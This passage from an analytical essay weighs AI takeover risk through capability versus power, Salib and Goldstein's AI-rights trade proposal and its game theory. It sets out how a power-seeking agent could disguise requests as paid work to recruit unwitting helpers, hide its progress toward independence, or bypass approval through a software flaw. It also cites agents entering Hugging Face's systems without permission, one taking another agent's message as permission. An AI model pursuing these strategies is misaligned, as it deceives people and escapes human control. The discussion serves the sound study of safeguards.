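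Another reply to Drexler is that customers want agents. Mollick asked Fable to run a business using twenty minutes of his time a month, which meant handing over the coordination that a user of separate services would have to do. Such demand gives companies a commercial reason to move away from Drexler's model, but it doesn't prove that every dangerous task needs such an agent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system can become more capable without gaining power if people limit what it may do and what it has access to. They think keeping capable systems from gaining too much power is more promising than trying to guarantee that an extremely powerful system will behave well. On this view,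 filling the gaps in a system's abilities makes it dangerous only if people also give it the means to act.

The distinction between capability and power works well for the strategist with no means of action, whose excellent plans could have no effect on anything. It works less well for a system skilled at hacking or persuasion, because these skills can produce access that nobody meant to give, as when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. But the same incident also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since the instructions and software from OpenAI's public product cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. How far people can separate capability from power seems to depend on which capability the system has, since a superhuman hacker may be able to get a bank account that a superhuman mathematician would have to be given.

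### A reason to keep people around

An agent that needs human skills has a reason not to harm the people who have them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) base a legal proposal on this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Companies currently own their AI systems and may switch off or retrain any that turn out to have the wrong goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable system with such goals would have a reason to attack first, and that people, knowing this, would too.

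They represent the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither side can credibly promise peace, because whoever breaks the promise first leaves nobody to enforce it.

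Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades under contracts that courts enforce. If each side earns 3 per trade, then after 1,667 trades it has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. An attack would end the trading, so each side would lose its future gains.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They set discounting aside and say in a footnote that it would generally just mean more rounds are needed. But with a discount factor of γ per round, trade that continues forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. If the two sides traded once a day, an agent would do better to attack if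 it valued a reward a year away at less than about 80% of the same reward today. Trade may therefore restrain shortsighted agents least, although many of them would also have little use for a large gain in power.

Uneven ability helps Salib and Goldstein's case. They picture AI systems that are far better than people at most tasks but less efficient at some "random-seeming set of jobs". As long as that lasts, people and AI systems can each sell what they do best. They argue that comparative advantage could keep trade going even after AI systems became better at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost work. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

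The example shows why Alice would hire Betty, given that Betty has an office and owns her own time, but not that Alice would refuse to take the office if she could. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that an AI system would pay people enough for their work to live on. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to offer, because the system's best strategy would again be to seize human resources.

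They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging about human motives, but it may not apply to an AI that could learn all of people's skills and make a million copies of itself.

Some critics worry that rights for AI systems would make it unlawful to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an emergency shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them, since the law already has ways to balance conflicting rights. If so, the agent would trade with people who could still shut it down and would have to weigh the risk of shutdown against the value of their help.

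### Manipulation, hired help and the wish to be independent

An agent that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and able to work, but not necessarily to leave them in control. As Levinstein and Rushing noted, a system that needs a supply of chips may have reason to control the people who make them. A persuasive system might not have to trade for what it needs, because it could get it by lying. Its dependence would then protect people only to the extent that they recognized the lies or could still refuse.

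Hired labour creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent asks people for help one at a time until someone either agrees or reports it. If each person has a 5% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of reporting it, the agent has a one in three chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it. If it needs three helpers, its chance falls to about 4%. But if it disguises each request as ordinary paid work, and half the people accept while only 1% report it, its chance is 98% for one helper and 94% for three.

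An agent's dependence on people is a much better safeguard when the helpers must understand the whole plan, as a lawyer would if the agent needed one to structure a takeover of a company. The agent may need people just as much for smaller tasks, but a person who drives a package across town or opens an account for a stranger sees only one small part of the plan, much like a programmer in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams who never ran the finished program.

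An agent also has an instrumental reason to stop needing people, because they can refuse, make mistakes, raise their prices or switch it off. Bostrom's qualification about cognitive enhancement applies here. An agent with reliable expert advice has less need to improve itself, so hiring Betty is sensible as long as she is reliable. The incentive to become independent creates a trade-off for anyone who hopes to control an AI system through its dependence on people. Withholding help more often makes the safeguard work better at the time, but it also gives the agent more to gain from learning to do without people.

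Peace could also break down before the agent becomes independent. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed last round. If both sides know that the agent will have no use for people after a certain date, neither has a reason to keep the peace on the last day of trade. Each side can foresee this, so it has a reason to break the peace the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An agent that was close to learning the missing skill might therefore hide its progress, and people who suspected this might shut it down early. An agent near absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, would have little need for trade to begin with.

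All of this assumes that the agent knows what it needs. An agent that overestimates its understanding of people will see little value in a human partner and may give up help it can't replace. Its weakness would make it depend on people without giving it a reason to treat them well.

### The coder that misjudges people

The agent that is excellent at coding but bad at judging people shows how much the kind of help matters. Suppose it wants more computing power. Its plan has a technical part, which it gets right 95% of the time, and also requires an engineer to approve a payment. The agent thinks the chance of approval is 80%, but it is actually 20%. Failure would be bad enough that the agent tries only if it thinks its overall chance of success is above 50%.

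| Arrangement | Success the agent expects | Does it try? | Actual chance if it tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 76% | Yes | 19% |
| With an adviser who predicts the engineer correctly | 19% | No | 19% |
| With a partner who can win the engineer over 80% of the time | 76% | Yes | 76% |
| With the same partner, who refuses half the time, as the agent knows | 38% | No | 38% |
| With the same partner, who refuses half the time, unknown to the agent | 76% | Yes | 38% |

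An adviser with a better knowledge of people prevents the attempt by correcting the error that made the agent reckless. If a partner instead uses that knowledge on the agent's behalf, the attempt is four times as likely to succeed, because the partner removes the obstacle that the agent had failed to see.

A human who knew the plan would probably behave more like the partner who often refuses, and might also warn the engineer. But the agent could ask her only to improve the wording of a routine payment request. She would then supply the missing skill without knowing its purpose, so she would see no moral reason to refuse.

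A second AI agent is cheaper and always available. But if it runs on the same model as the first, it may share the belief that the engineer will agree, and then it is no use as an adviser. An agent with different strengths could correct the mistake if the first agent listened to it. Listening can also be risky. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent took a message from another as permission for a step it had hesitated over. The second agent's instructions matter too. An agent told only to write a persuasive email has little reason to ask what the payment is for, while one responsible for the whole project might ask at once.

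The agent may also find a software flaw that lets it proceed without the engineer's approval. It can then use its coding skill instead of relying on a partner. Its poor judgement may still matter later, when the engineer notices the missing computing power and the agent has to guess her response.

Researchers could test Morris and colleagues' two guesses by giving the same agent the same opportunity alone, with an adviser, with a willing partner and with a partner who is free to refuse. They could count attempts separately from successes. If the reassuring guess is right, an agent that needs a partner, even one that can disguise what it is asking for, should gain power less often than an agent with more even abilities.
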